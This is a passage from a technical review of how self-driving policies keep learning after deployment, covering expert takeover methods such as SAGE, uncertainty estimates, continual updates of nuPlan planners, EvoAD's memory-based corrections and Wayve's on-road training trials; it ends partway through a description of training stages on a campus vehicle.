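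The guarantee therefore holds only if the estimates are accurate, the reward reflects what matters, and traffic continues to behave as it did in the data. Confidence in a single decision doesn't carry over to a whole fleet or a long drive. If a bound holds with 99 percent probability in each of 100 independent situations, the chance that it holds in all of them is about 37 percent.

A car that always does at least as well as the trusted policy can also still get worse after an update. In the left-turn test, its success rate could fall from 94.8 to 70 percent and still be higher than when it started. Engineers could try to prevent such a fall by making each improved version the new trusted policy. But if each update has a 95 percent chance of being no worse than the version before it, the chance that none of 14 updates in a row makes the car worse is only 49 percent.

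### SAGE: takeover when predicted danger is high

Self-aware guided exploration (SAGE), the method in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, estimates how dangerous the next moments will be under the learned policy, rather than comparing the two policies. If the estimate is too high, SAGE gives control to an expert, which can be a person, a rule-based controller or another trained policy.

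The estimate comes from an ensemble of networks that predict what will happen next. Each network predicts the next state, the probability of a safety violation such as a collision, and a standard deviation, which is how far it expects the actual result to differ from its prediction. SAGE combines these into a number that the paper calls *fear*:

F = β·ĉ + (1 − β)·σ̂.

Here ĉ is the predicted probability of a violation, σ̂ is the average of the networks' standard deviations after rescaling, and β is a weight between 0 and 1. SAGE can also apply the formula to predictions several steps ahead.

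The expert takes over when F exceeds a threshold τ, which depends on how well the networks have been predicting:

τ = τ_max − ρ(C)·(τ_max − τ_min).

C, which the paper calls *curiosity*, is the distance between the next state the networks predict and the one the car then observes. The function ρ rescales C using a moving average of recent values. Large prediction errors lower the threshold, so the expert takes over sooner.

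Suppose β is 0.6 and the threshold can range from 0.3 to 0.7. With a predicted violation probability of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.3, F is 0.42. If recent predictions have been good and ρ is 0.2, the threshold is 0.62 and the learned policy keeps control. If they have been poor and ρ is 0.9, the threshold is 0.34 and the expert takes over.

However, the threshold falls late, because SAGE can measure a prediction error only after the next observation arrives. The moving average may also adjust to large errors, so that after a long stretch on unfamiliar roads they count as normal and the threshold rises again, even though the networks still predict badly.

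Once the expert has taken over, it keeps control for a short time so that the car doesn't switch rapidly back and forth. SAGE records what the expert does and trains the learned policy to imitate it. Each example has the weight

exp(Q_expert − Q_learned),

where the two Qs are the estimated returns of the expert's action and the learned policy's action. If the expert's action is better by 1, the weight is about 2.7, and if it is worse by 1, the weight is about 0.37. Imitation is therefore selective, which leaves the policy room to improve on the expert, as it did in the robot tests where it learned to steer behind an obstacle instead of stopping.

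The policy also continues to learn from rewards, with a Lagrangian penalty that keeps average fear below a target. This penalty discourages situations that would trigger a takeover.

### Adversarial traffic and a change of route

The largest test used 500 short scenarios from Waymo's recorded driving, 400 for training and 100 for testing. In the adversarial versions, software changed the other vehicles' paths to make dangerous encounters more likely, such as a car cutting in sharply. The comparison methods were SAC, TD3, which is another standard learning algorithm, and FNI-RL, an earlier safe-learning method that also predicts danger. These are the averages over five training runs on the test scenarios:

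| | SAGE | FNI-RL | SAC | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, normal traffic | 8.8% | 12.4% | 21.2% | 20.6% |
| Collisions, adversarial traffic | 13.2% | 29.0% | 43.8% | 46.6% |
| Success, normal traffic | 88.4% | 83.8% | 71.0% | 73.4% |
| Success, adversarial traffic | 79.6% | 63.8% | 46.8% | 44.0% |
| Speed in m/s, normal traffic | 8.79 | 8.87 | 9.26 | 9.43 |
| Speed in m/s, adversarial traffic | 7.94 | 8.07 | 8.38 | 8.52 |

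In adversarial traffic, SAGE had 70 percent fewer collisions than SAC and drove only about 5 percent slower. It had less than half as many collisions as FNI-RL at nearly the same speed. SAGE still crashed in about one in eight adversarial scenarios, but this is a poor estimate of its crash rate in everyday traffic because the software deliberately made these encounters dangerous.

The source of the gain is less clear. The expert was a policy that the researchers had trained with standard reinforcement learning until it stopped improving. By the paper's convention, that means SAC, which crashed in 43.8 percent of the adversarial tests. The expert may have had better training, or the penalty on fear may have produced most of the gain. The results table doesn't include the expert, so readers can't tell how much the expert's takeovers helped the car.

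Another experiment tested the effect of changing the route. The car drove one route for 1,000 episodes, then another for 500 with a different layout and new kinds of traffic, including buses, fire engines and ambulances. The learned policy controlled only the car's acceleration, while the simulator handled lane changes. After the change of route, the success rates of SAC and FNI-RL fell clearly, while SAGE's fell much less and recovered faster. Fear and takeovers increased at first, then declined as the car learned.

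But the researchers had already trained a separate expert on each route, and the second expert supervised SAGE on the second route. SAC and FNI-RL had no such help. A company that already had a policy for the new route could use that policy instead. The experiment shows that a car can learn a new route quickly from an expert trained on it, but not that the car can adapt to a route that is also new to the expert. Part of SAGE's advantage during training may also have come directly from the expert's driving.

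In a third experiment, run in CARLA, a pedestrian stepped out from in front of a parked truck. The expert had learned from human driving and corrections. SAGE collided at first but responded more and more safely, while a standard learning algorithm kept failing in similar ways even after long training. The early collisions are to be expected, because SAGE predicts danger from experience and has little basis for associating a parked truck with danger until it has encountered such a pedestrian.

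### What the uncertainty term measures

A network can be uncertain for two reasons. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, such as whether an approaching driver will turn, and more data won't remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks as the car learns. The car needs an estimate of epistemic uncertainty to recognize when a situation is unfamiliar.

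SAGE's σ̂ is meant to provide that warning, but it averages the standard deviations that the networks predict. Training fits each network's standard deviation to the scatter in the data, so σ̂ mainly measures randomness. It doesn't include how much the networks disagree.

For example, suppose five networks predict that an oncoming car will be 10, 14, 18, 22 and 26 metres away, each with a standard deviation of half a metre. These predictions are too far apart to locate the car reliably, with a standard deviation of 5.7 metres between them. But SAGE averages the networks' individual standard deviations, which gives only half a metre. In a familiar situation where drivers behave unpredictably, the networks might all predict 18 metres with a standard deviation of 3 metres. Before rescaling, SAGE's uncertainty term would then be six times as high, even though the networks agree.

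The uncertainty term therefore doesn't have to rise in unfamiliar situations, because the networks have no data there from which to learn what standard deviation to predict. It may still rise in practice. Fear increased after the change of route, but fear also includes the predicted probability of a violation, so the increase doesn't show that the uncertainty term worked. The prediction error gives some protection, but only after a prediction has been wrong. Adding the variance of the networks' predictions to the formula would be a simple improvement.

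*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) measures epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately. Its network has several output branches, called heads, each trained on different data to predict the whole range of possible returns. Disagreement between the heads indicates epistemic uncertainty, and the spread of the worst predicted returns for the chosen action indicates aleatoric uncertainty. If either is unusually high, the car follows an expert's advice for a short period, then has to wait before it can request advice again. At simulated intersections without signals, this improved success by 5 to 7 percent over the same learning algorithm without advice.

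The method helps the car learn, but it would be a poor safety system on a road. The waiting period and an overall limit on advice may force the car to continue alone while it is uncertain. "Unusually high" is also relative, because the threshold is a percentile of recent values. With a 90th-percentile threshold, about a tenth of recent values would exceed it even for an expert driver on a familiar road. In an entirely unfamiliar city, the share would return to about a tenth once new values had replaced the old ones.

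Disagreement also has limits as a warning. In one example from the ten-network study, the variance between the networks was 0.005 for a situation they had trained on 431 times, 0.013 for one they had trained on 38 times, and 0.017 for one they had never trained on. The last two values are close, which helps explain why that method also counts training examples. Networks with the same design can also agree on a wrong answer when they lack data.

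Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, use uncertainty to choose between two learned policies. A person first supervises the car in a simulator and takes over when necessary. The car learns a human-guided policy by giving the person's actions a value of +1 and the actions they replaced a value of −1. A copy of this policy then continues to learn from rewards. The car uses the copy only when the probability that it will do better is above 85 percent:

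P = 1 − Φ((Q_g − Q_r)/√(σ_r² + σ_g²)) > 0.85.

Q_g and Q_r are the expected returns of the human-guided policy and the copy, σ_g and σ_r are the standard deviations of their returns, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The standard deviations again measure how much returns vary, not the uncertainty in the estimated averages. If both standard deviations are 50, the copy's expected return must be 73 points higher than the human-guided policy's before the car uses the copy, no matter how much data the car has collected.

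In MetaDrive, after 50,000 steps, 15,000 of them with human data, the human-guided policy reached its destination in 83 percent of test drives and had 0.31 collisions per drive. After another 950,000 steps without human help, it reached its destination in 91 percent of test drives and had 0.16 collisions per drive. The car had 176 collisions during training, compared with about 7,400 for the same type of learning algorithm without human guidance.

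Li and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the combination can fall below the human-guided policy. With their threshold, however, the loss term in the printed formula becomes a gain that grows as results become more variable, which can't be right. If the value estimates were exact, the combination would do no worse than the human-guided policy. In the experiments, checking confidence reduced the drop in performance but did not prevent it. When the car began to learn from rewards, performance fell by 20 percent with the confidence check, by 50 percent when the car compared only average returns, and by 70 percent when it abandoned the human-guided policy altogether.

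### When the trusted policy is wrong

In a new situation, a confidence-based rule gives control to the trusted policy because there are no data to support the learned one. But the trusted policy may not be a good choice, since its designers may not have foreseen the situation either.

In SAGE's trials on a small wheeled robot, a classical planner, which calculates a path from rules about motion and obstacles, completed all 40 runs on two courses with fixed obstacles, but only 8 of 20 and 10 of 20 runs on two courses with a moving obstacle. The policy trained with SAGE completed all 80 runs. A robot that switched to the classical planner whenever an obstacle began to move would have failed more than half the time.

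A guarantee of doing at least as well as the trusted policy is worth little where that policy often fails. If the trusted policy completes 40 percent of runs in some new situation, the guarantee allows a 60 percent failure rate. To avoid this problem, the dynamically conservative planner relies on the assumption that a sufficiently cautious fallback can prevent failure in unexpected situations. That assumption may not hold in the middle of a junction. The planner also excludes cases in which a crash is unavoidable.

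A takeover can also replace a good action with a bad one. Abouelazm and colleagues warn that this can happen with learned experts, which may perform poorly outside the situations they trained in. If the car learns from a bad takeover, its later driving can suffer too. The human-guided method assigns the replaced action a value of −1 even if it would have worked. SAGE gives less weight to expert actions that seem worse than the car's own, but it relies on the car's value estimates, which are likely to be poor in the situations where the car needs an expert.

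Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, study a more realistic case than SAGE's change of route, because their expert learned to drive in a simpler environment than the one where it supervises the car. They point out that the expert's actions may be safe but inefficient, or unsuitable for the new traffic. The expert takes over based on a measured safety cost, calculated from the time gap to other vehicles, rather than on uncertainty. The threshold for a takeover adapts to the car's recent safety record, so the expert intervenes less as the car improves. The car had 75 percent fewer crashes and drove 6.9 percent faster than with a method that used only a Lagrangian penalty.

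Huang and colleagues give less weight to expert actions that the learned policy would be very unlikely to take. This limits the harm from unsuitable advice, but it may also weaken good advice. If the learned policy tends to do something dangerous, the right correction may be an action it would almost never take.

A human driver can correct either policy, but only if they see the failure in time. In *Autonomous Driving Policy Continual Learning With One-Shot Disengagement Case*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2022) note that takeovers in normal driving are rare and that a particular kind may occur only once. Engineers could write a new rule for each case, but this takes work and the rule may conflict with other functions. The paper instead proposes a system that improves automatically after a single case. One case can show that the trusted policy failed, but not that a new policy is reliably better,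 so a switching rule that waits for strong evidence would leave the trusted policy in control the next time the situation occurs.

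## Recorded driving: whether updates improve the deployed planner

A company that updates its planner through releases replaces the whole planner each time, so it needs to know beforehand whether the retrained version drives better than the deployed one. Recorded driving suits this comparison because engineers can run both versions on the same real scenes. SAGE's tests on Waymo scenarios also used recorded traffic, but they compared learning methods with one another, not an updated planner with the one it would replace.

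### Why new training erases old skills

Training changes a network's parameters in whatever direction reduces the error on the current samples. If g_new is the gradient of that error and η the step size, each step subtracts η·g_new from the parameters. The error on old samples then changes by approximately

−η·(g_old · g_new).

The old error also falls if the two gradients point in similar directions, but rises if they conflict. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't detect this rise because the old samples are no longer in the training data. For example, training on samples of cars waiting in a queue can make a planner slower to set off at a green light, because the same parameters influence both behaviors. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier abilities *catastrophic forgetting*.

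*Replay* mixes stored old samples into the new training with some weight λ. The change in old error becomes

−η·(g_old · g_new + λ·|g_old|²),

and the added term always pushes the old error down. If g_old · g_new is −0.2, |g_old|² is 1 and λ is 0.25, the old error now falls slightly instead of rising. Replay protects only what the stored samples represent.

*Adapters* are small trainable networks inserted between the layers of a planner whose original weights stay frozen. An adapter turns a layer's output x into x + U·f(D·x), where D compresses x from, say, 128 numbers to 16, f is a fixed nonlinear function and U expands the result back to the original size. U starts at zero, so the planner initially drives exactly as before. Because the original weights never change, engineers can restore the old planner by removing the adapters. While in place, the adapters affect old scenes as well as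 new ones. If the same adapters are trained on one kind of scene after another, they can also forget what they learned from earlier kinds.

*LoRA* instead adds a small trainable correction to existing weight matrices. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) studied driving models that interpret images and text, and found that LoRA has difficulty adapting them from general training data to driving scenes. The paper's alternative adapts the prompts rather than the weights, and picks among several driving experts according to cues such as visibility and traffic density.

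*Gradient projection* changes the weights only in directions that old inputs don't use. A layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, so a change ΔW alters the output by ΔW·x. Engineers store the main directions of the old inputs and remove any part of ΔW that acts along them. This makes ΔW·x zero for inputs in those directions, so the layer's output for them doesn't change. But free directions run out as the planner learns more.

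### Seven updates to two planners

In *Continual Drive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested these remedies on PlanTF and Diffusion Planner. Both planners take in a map and the positions of other road users instead of camera images, and both learned by imitating recorded human drivers. The deployed checkpoint was the published version for Diffusion Planner and, for PlanTF, a version the researchers had trained themselves, not one in service.

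The data came from nuPlan, a collection of real driving logs with its own simulator. The researchers updated each planner on seven groups of scenes in turn:

1. Starting straight across a junction with traffic lights
2. Following a vehicle
3. High sideways acceleration
4. Driving near several vehicles
5. Waiting for pedestrians
6. Passing pick-up and drop-off areas
7. Standing in traffic

The sequence is artificial, since the researchers sorted existing logs into groups instead of following the order in which a fleet would have collected them. The group labels are also loose, so the results describe updates on seven mixtures of scenes rather than seven separate skills. In five of the seven groups, fewer than 5 percent of the training samples belong to the scene type the group is named after, and the pick-up group contains only car-park scenes.

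Li and colleagues trained each planner on the sequence with four methods: fine-tuning of all weights, adapters alone, adapters with replay, and adapters with gradient projection. Replay kept 512 samples from each completed group. They ran every combination of planner and method twice in the order above, with different random seeds, and once in reverse, for a total of 24 core runs.

In the main test, the planner drove 56 recorded scenarios in the simulator, eight from each group. Each lasts 20 seconds, for a total of less than 19 minutes of driving. The closed-loop score runs from 0 to 1. A planner passes a scenario if it causes no collision, stays on the drivable area, drives in the right direction and makes at least a fifth of the recorded driver's progress.

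### No update beat the deployed checkpoint

The table gives closed-loop scores after all seven updates, with the other road users following their recorded paths. "Lost" counts scenarios that the deployed checkpoint passed and the updated planner failed, and "gained" counts the reverse. The last column comes from a larger test of 630 scenarios.

| | Forward | Forward, second seed | Reverse | Lost / gained, forward | Larger test, forward |
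|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PlanTF, deployed** | 0.528 | 0.528 | 0.528 | – | 0.551 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.258 | 0.289 | 0.364 | 19 / 4 | 0.310 |
| Adapters | 0.378 | 0.321 | 0.454 | 12 / 4 | 0.434 |
| Adapters, replay | 0.454 | 0.428 | 0.482 | 9 / 5 | 0.496 |
| Adapters, projection | 0.406 | 0.367 | 0.510 | 9 / 3 | 0.482 |
| **Diffusion Planner, deployed** | 0.823 | 0.823 | 0.823 | – | 0.851 |
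| Full fine-tuning | 0.538 | 0.488 | 0.679 | 14 / 3 | 0.538 |
| Adapters | 0.318 | 0.364 | 0.776 | 28 / 2 | 0.330 |
| Adapters, replay | 0.828 | 0.824 | 0.786 | 1 / 2 | 0.820 |
| Adapters, projection | 0.832 | 0.745 | 0.821 | 1 / 3 | 0.829 |

No method measurably improved on the deployed checkpoint. Li and colleagues computed 96 confidence intervals for the final change in score or pass rate, with and without reacting traffic, and none lay entirely above zero. PlanTF got worse with every method, and full fine-tuning halved its score. For Diffusion Planner, replay and projection mostly prevented this decline but produced no clear gain.

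The test on 56 scenarios could easily have missed a small improvement. To have an 80 percent chance of being detected, a change in score had to be at least about 0.17 for PlanTF or 0.14 for Diffusion Planner. The larger test makes a missed improvement less likely, because all eight updated planners scored below their deployed checkpoints. Diffusion Planner with replay scored 0.820, compared with 0.851 for its deployed checkpoint, so its tie in the smaller test may have been a slight loss. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the larger test, whose 630 scenarios amount to only three and a half hours of driving.

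LoRA was a partial exception. It caused less damage than adapters when the group of cars standing in traffic came last. In other orders, a few LoRA runs finished up to 0.022 above the deployed checkpoint, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

Most of Diffusion Planner's collapse with adapters came from a single update. After six groups, its score was only 0.038 below the deployed checkpoint's. Training on cars standing in traffic then lowered the score by another 0.468. In another experiment, which used 10,000 samples from every group, this update still did far more damage than any other, so group size was not the only cause. The training recipe may have contributed, because the published weights were a running average over many training steps and the researchers kept no such average during the updates.

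In the reverse order, the same group came first. The planner's performance collapsed immediately, but the next update repaired most of the damage, and the planner finished with a score of 0.776. That score does not show the collapse, but if the company had released every version, its cars would have driven with the damaged planner until the next release.

Replay couldn't prevent the collapse in the reverse order because it had no stored samples yet. None of the methods kept samples from the planner's original training, so replay protected skills learned in earlier updates but did not directly protect those of the deployed checkpoint. A company that still has its original training data could replay that too, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

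Gradient projection had two other weaknesses. In one closely traced Diffusion Planner run, the stored directions filled all 16 dimensions of the input to U after the third group, so U could learn nothing more from the fourth group on. Projection also protected D only partially, because the optimiser rescales each parameter's step afterwards, which can push the step back into a protected direction. For example, if the protected direction is (1, 1), a step of (2, −2) doesn't affect it, but halving the second number gives (2, −1), which does. About 10 percent of the change to D fell in protected directions.

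Li and colleagues also trained each planner on all seven groups together, in random order. PlanTF with full fine-tuning then scored 0.480, compared with 0.258 when it learned the groups one after another, and Diffusion Planner with adapters scored 0.822, compared with 0.318. But neither planner exceeded its deployed score with either method. Learning the groups in sequence therefore explains much of the loss but not the lack of improvement.

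### Lower error, worse driving

Part of the explanation may be that the planners were trained to imitate recorded drivers, and better imitation does not necessarily mean better driving. An open-loop test measures imitation as the average distance between the path the planner proposes from a recorded moment and the path the human drove. This error fell in 6 of the 12 PlanTF runs, while the closed-loop score fell in all 12. With replay in the forward order, the average error improved from 3.56 to 3.03 metres, but the closed-loop score dropped from 0.528 to 0.454.

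The two tests can disagree because errors accumulate only in closed loop. Suppose a planner steers five centimetres too far left every half second. In an open-loop test, every plan starts from the human driver's position, so the error stays at five centimetres. In closed loop, 40 such errors add up to two metres in 20 seconds unless the planner corrects them. The car may also reach positions that don't appear in the human driving data it was trained on, where imitation gives it little guidance. A half-metre error also adds the same amount to the average distance whether it is towards an empty lane or a cyclist, although the error towards the cyclist matters much more.

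A company that released every version with a lower open-loop error would have approved those six PlanTF versions, all of which drove worse. Relying on open-loop error can also lead a company to reject a useful update. At the end of the forward sequence, PlanTF with adapters was trained on cars standing in traffic. Its open-loop error on the other groups rose by 1.56 metres, but its closed-loop score on them rose by 0.226, and it passed 13 more scenarios without failing any it had passed before.

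Open-loop tests are still good at detecting a collapse in performance. In Diffusion Planner's worst run, for example, the error rose from 2.98 to 11.17 metres. Open-loop tests are therefore useful as a quick first check, but release decisions should depend on closed-loop results.

Recorded vehicles don't react to the planner, so the researchers repeated the closed-loop tests with vehicles that adjust their speed to the traffic ahead. The verdict stayed the same in 36 of 48 comparisons with the deployed checkpoint. But these vehicles ended up a median of 11.8 metres from their recorded positions, so the more the traffic reacts, the less the test matches the recording. Twenty-second tests are also too short to show many problems that build up slowly, such as a car blocking a junction for several minutes.

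### A loss that the usual measure misses

Research on forgetting usually reports *backward transfer*, which is the final score on an earlier group minus the score just after the planner learned that group, averaged over earlier groups. This measures whether the planner kept what it learned, but not whether it became worse than the deployed checkpoint.

Suppose the deployed checkpoint scores 0.53 on following a vehicle. Updates on other groups lower the score to 0.38, training on the group itself raises it to 0.40, and the score is 0.39 at the end of the sequence. Backward transfer is only −0.01, although the score has fallen by 0.14 since deployment.

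This is close to what happened to PlanTF. With seven groups, six of which have later updates,

final change = change up to learning + (6/7) × backward transfer,

where "change up to learning" compares the score just after the planner learned each group with the deployed score. Across the 12 PlanTF runs, the change up to learning averaged −0.130 and backward transfer −0.007, for a final change of about −0.135. By the usual measure PlanTF had forgotten almost nothing.

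The loss began with the first update, which accounted for 44 to 93 percent of the change up to learning in the main forward runs, depending on the method. This happened even though PlanTF had already trained on that update's group before deployment. In all 24 runs, the updates also lowered the average closed-loop score on groups not yet used for an update.

Li and colleagues excluded an eighth group, high-speed driving, from the updates. The deployed Diffusion Planner passed all eight of the group's test scenarios. In the main forward runs, it passed three after full fine-tuning and one after training with adapters alone, while replay and projection preserved all eight passes. An operator who tested only the situations covered by an update would have missed the new failures.

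### Scenarios the planner used to pass

Even a comparison with the deployed checkpoint can mislead if it uses only an average, because a scenario that the update fixes offsets one that it breaks. Operators decide where their cars may drive partly by what the cars can already handle, so they are more likely to know about and avoid an old failure than a new one. If an update breaks a manoeuvre that the cars perform every day, passengers face the new failure immediately. Before releasing an update, an operator therefore needs to know how many scenarios the deployed checkpoint passed and the update fails.

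Across the 12 PlanTF runs, the final planners failed 146 scenarios that the deployed checkpoint had passed and passed 56 that it had failed. Averages can hide such changes. Between learning each group and the end of the sequence, PlanTF lost 116 passes and gained 117, so backward transfer in the pass rate was almost zero.

Some of these changes depend on chance in training. Two PlanTF runs with the same method and order but different random seeds had different outcomes on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios. The simulator gives the same result every time, so a lost pass is a real change in that version of the planner, but training again with another seed might cause failures in other scenarios. Engineers therefore have to test the exact version they intend to release and look at each lost pass, since a collision and a car that barely moves both count as a failure.

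### Learning from the planner's own mistakes

A planner can improve much more if its training targets its own failures. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a planner drive nuPlan scenarios in closed loop and collected moments from up to four seconds before it crashed or left the road. They added near misses and moments when it waited or started moving differently from the human driver.

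At each of these moments, software scored up to 1,024 alternative paths for safety, progress, comfort and whether they stayed on the road and route. If no path was feasible, the software discarded the moment, because by then even a good driver could not have recovered. Otherwise, the planner trained on the best alternatives and on stored corrections from earlier rounds.

On a set of difficult scenarios, the planner's score rose from 60.67 to 83.51 out of 100 over five rounds. Fine-tuning on human recordings of the same scenarios raised it only to 60.79. This supports the suspicion that more imitation was the wrong remedy in Li and colleagues' experiments. Replay again prevented forgetting. Without it, the score fell from 79.51 to 76.17 in the last round.

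The rounds also show a trade-off between safety and progress. After the first round, the collision score, where higher is safer, rose from 75.55 to 91.36, but the progress score fell from 94.81 to 74.68. By the fifth round, progress had recovered to 91.80. The collision score fell from 94.85 in the third round to 93.20 in the fifth, while the overall score kept rising.

The main weakness is that Gong and colleagues tested the planner on the same scenarios that had supplied its corrections. Their scoring rules also measure much the same qualities as the nuPlan score. The planner's score rose from 65.25 to 78.38 when other vehicles reacted, so it had not just memorised their recorded paths. The experiment shows that a planner can correct known mistakes, but not how it would drive in new scenes.

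### EvoAD: adding memories instead of changing weights

A frozen planner can't forget through retraining. An early system with a memory, *DiLu* (2023), used a large language model to reason about past drives, but it needed 5 to 10 seconds per decision and still made things up. EvoAD, by Yang and colleagues, replaces the language model with smaller networks that work on a numerical description of the scene from above:

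1. The frozen planner proposes 256 paths, and a filter removes the clearly unsuitable ones.
2. A *world model*, a network that predicts how a scene will develop, imagines the result of each remaining path. It produces a compact set of numbers, not a picture.
3. An evaluator ranks the paths using these predictions, and the car drives the best one.
4. The system adds the imagined future to its record of the drive. Yang and colleagues call this reflection.
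5. In a similar scene, the correcting network uses that record to propose small changes aimed at the weakest part of the score, such as progress or distance to other vehicles.
6. The corrected paths join the planner's original proposals, and the evaluator ranks them all again.

On the NAVSIM benchmark of recorded scenes, the original planner scored 88.3 out of 100. EvoAD raised the score to 90.6 in its first round, before it used any memories, and later to 93.4. Nearly half of the total gain therefore came from better ranking of the planner's own paths. On the benchmark's second version, the score rose from 84.2 to 91.5.

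The correcting network added only 0.6 points to the fifth-round result, and much of the remaining gain probably came from retrying the same scenes. Yang and colleagues also tried memories from other recordings, which is a fairer test of whether experience carries over to new places. As this memory grew to 18,000 scenes, the second-round score rose slightly, from 92.09 to 92.44.

NAVSIM scores a single short plan against recorded traffic, so a higher score may not mean better driving over a longer stretch. In experiments by Li and colleagues, joint training with full fine-tuning raised PlanTF's result on a similar open-loop measure from 0.760 to 0.834 but lowered its closed-loop score from 0.528 to 0.480. EvoAD also improved on a harder benchmark with reactive traffic, from 31.3 to 41.4 over eleven rounds. Yang and colleagues have not yet tested EvoAD beyond the NAVSIM family of benchmarks.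 They suggest that better world models and retrieval that accounts for uncertainty could make its corrections more reliable.

### What a wrong memory could do

In the experiments, the benchmark supplied an exact score for every path. Yang and colleagues suggest that a real car could instead use human takeovers, jerky motion and drifting out of the lane. If the car cut in smoothly but forced a cyclist to brake hard, none of these signals would detect the problem, and the system could store the manoeuvre as a success.

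Such an error could last, because EvoAD keeps one record per scene and overwrites it only if a new path scores strictly higher. If the dangerous manoeuvre wrongly received 98, a safe path that correctly scores 92 would never replace it, however often the car drove that safe path. Under the same rule, a risky path that happened to end well once can replace a reliable one.

EvoAD can also retrieve a correct memory for the wrong scene. It measures the similarity of two scenes by the angle between the vectors that describe them. If a vector contains 100 equal numbers and one drops to zero, the similarity between the old and new vectors is still 0.995 out of 1. A child at the kerb might change only a few numbers, so the system could retrieve a path from a scene where the pavement was empty.

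Several parts of the design limit the harm. The corrections are small, the planner's original paths remain available, and the car drives a corrected path only if the evaluator ranks it above the alternatives. During training, the correcting network sometimes works without the stored scores, so it relies less on memories that fit badly. But the evaluator and the retrieval use features from the same scene encoder, so if the encoder misses the child, the evaluator may approve the path for the same reason the system retrieved it. Yang and colleagues did not test the system with deliberately wrong memories.

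Engineers can delete a bad entry from the planner's memory without retraining the planner, which is much easier than removing bad behaviour from its weights. They would have to find the entry first, though, and a memory that grows on the road can change the car's behaviour after every drive. Yang and colleagues note that the memory can be frozen once it is rich enough. A company could then compare it with the deployed version like any other release, but the car would learn nothing new until the next release.

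## Physical vehicles: learning on test sites and roads

In most experiments so far, the policy changed only in simulation. Even the Tongji car that overtook virtual vehicles on a test site used a policy that no longer changed. A few research teams have let a real vehicle update its policy from its own driving, usually with a person ready to take over.

### Fifteen minutes on a private road

The best-known trial comes from Wayve, a British company that develops driving software. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, taught a small electric Renault to follow a lane on 250 metres of private road. They cite an earlier experiment, from 2007, in which a car learned to follow a GPS path in an area without obstacles.

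The Renault had one forward-facing camera, and its network started with random weights. The reward was forward speed, and an episode ended when the safety driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h. The value of a state was therefore the distance the car was expected to travel before someone stopped it. This reward requires no map or lane definition. After each episode, the driver returned the car to the middle of the lane while an on-board computer adjusted the network, which took about 25 seconds.

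The car explored by adding random variation to its steering and speed. Kendall and colleagues describe a direct trade-off in which larger variations expose the car to more situations but are harder for a safety driver to anticipate than small ones that soon die away. The driver's nerves and reactions therefore limited how much the car could explore.

The best version learned the route in 11 episodes, which took 15 minutes and covered 195.5 metres in total, less than the length of the route. It compressed each camera image into a short list of numbers before choosing an action. A version that used the raw image needed 35 episodes and 37 minutes, and the driver still had to take over once in the test. Driving straight at constant speed led to 11 takeovers, so the route required steering.

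The perfect score rests on limited evidence. The paper reports only the best result for each version, and no takeovers in 250 metres is compatible with a true rate of one every 83 metres. Kendall and colleagues had also tuned the learning settings in a simulator beforehand. The task did not include other traffic. When another driver wanted to use the road, the team could end the episode and restore the network to its earlier state, so the car learned nothing from the encounter.

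### The limits of a takeover as a teacher

Kendall and colleagues point out that takeovers become rarer as the car improves, which weakens the learning signal. If ten takeovers are enough to halve the takeover rate, a car that needs one every 20 metres reaches ten within 200 metres, while a car that needs one every 1,000 kilometres has to drive 10,000 kilometres for the same relative improvement.

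A takeover also comes some time after the mistake that made it necessary. With the paper's discount factor of 0.9 and ten decisions per second, a reward two seconds away counts for an eighth as much as an immediate one. That weight is enough to correct a drift towards the edge of a lane at walking or jogging speed. At a junction, the mistake may be a decision to pull out several seconds before the takeover, which would then have hardly any effect on what the system learns about that decision.

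The car can also earn a good score by avoiding difficult manoeuvres. Kendall and colleagues give the example of right turns in Britain, which cross oncoming traffic. To address this, they suggest rewards that depend on the navigation command.

Wayve was nevertheless optimistic at the time. According to Osborne Clarke's *Is there a better way for autonomous cars to learn to drive?*, the company imagined a fleet that started at 95 percent of a human driver's quality and, by learning from takeovers, perhaps reached 96 percent in a day, 98 percent in a week and 99 percent in a month. But the failure rate would have to keep falling quickly even as the car had fewer failures to learn from.

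By December 2019, Wayve's research had turned to a different method, in which the system learned by copying human driving (Wayve, 2019). The company called the lane-following trial its first technical demonstration. Microsoft, which works with Wayve, says that Wayve pre-trains its current model on data from test cars and simulation. Wayve (2026) describes a "fleet learning loop" of training, evaluating and deploying models, which resembles the release route more than the 2018 trial.

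Wayve's cars began carrying Uber passengers in London on 3 September 2026. Nordqvist (2026), in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*, reports that a licensed driver sits behind the wheel, and that Transport for London approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year trial. Mercedes-Benz plans to offer Wayve's software as driver assistance in production cars within two years, according to Musa (2026), in *Mercedes to bring Wayve AI Driver to consumer vehicles*.

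### H-DSAC: learning from what the driver overrides

The Renault learned that a takeover was bad, but not what it should have done instead. *From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the driver's actions as well as the takeovers. Its method, human-guided distributional soft actor-critic (H-DSAC), labels each human action +1 and the action it replaced −1, as the confidence-guided method described earlier does.

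Most driving has no label, because nobody intervenes. H-DSAC spreads values backwards through these stretches by setting each action's value slightly closer to zero than the next one's. At ten steps per second, if each step keeps 99 percent of the value, an action one second before an overridden action gets about −0.90, and one five seconds before gets about −0.61. This example ignores a small bonus that the method adds for varied actions. This way, the car can learn to avoid situations that lead to takeovers, even if the driver reacts only at the end.

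There is no other reward. The designers therefore don't have to weigh speed against collisions, but the car also isn't directly rewarded for driving better than its supervisor.

Li and colleagues trained a vehicle on campus roads at Tianjin University. A driver could override it with the steering wheel, the pedals or a button. The training went through several stages:

- In the first 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes, the vehicle drove almost at random and the driver took over often.
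- By 40,000 steps it could drive straight, but its speed still fluctuated noticeably.
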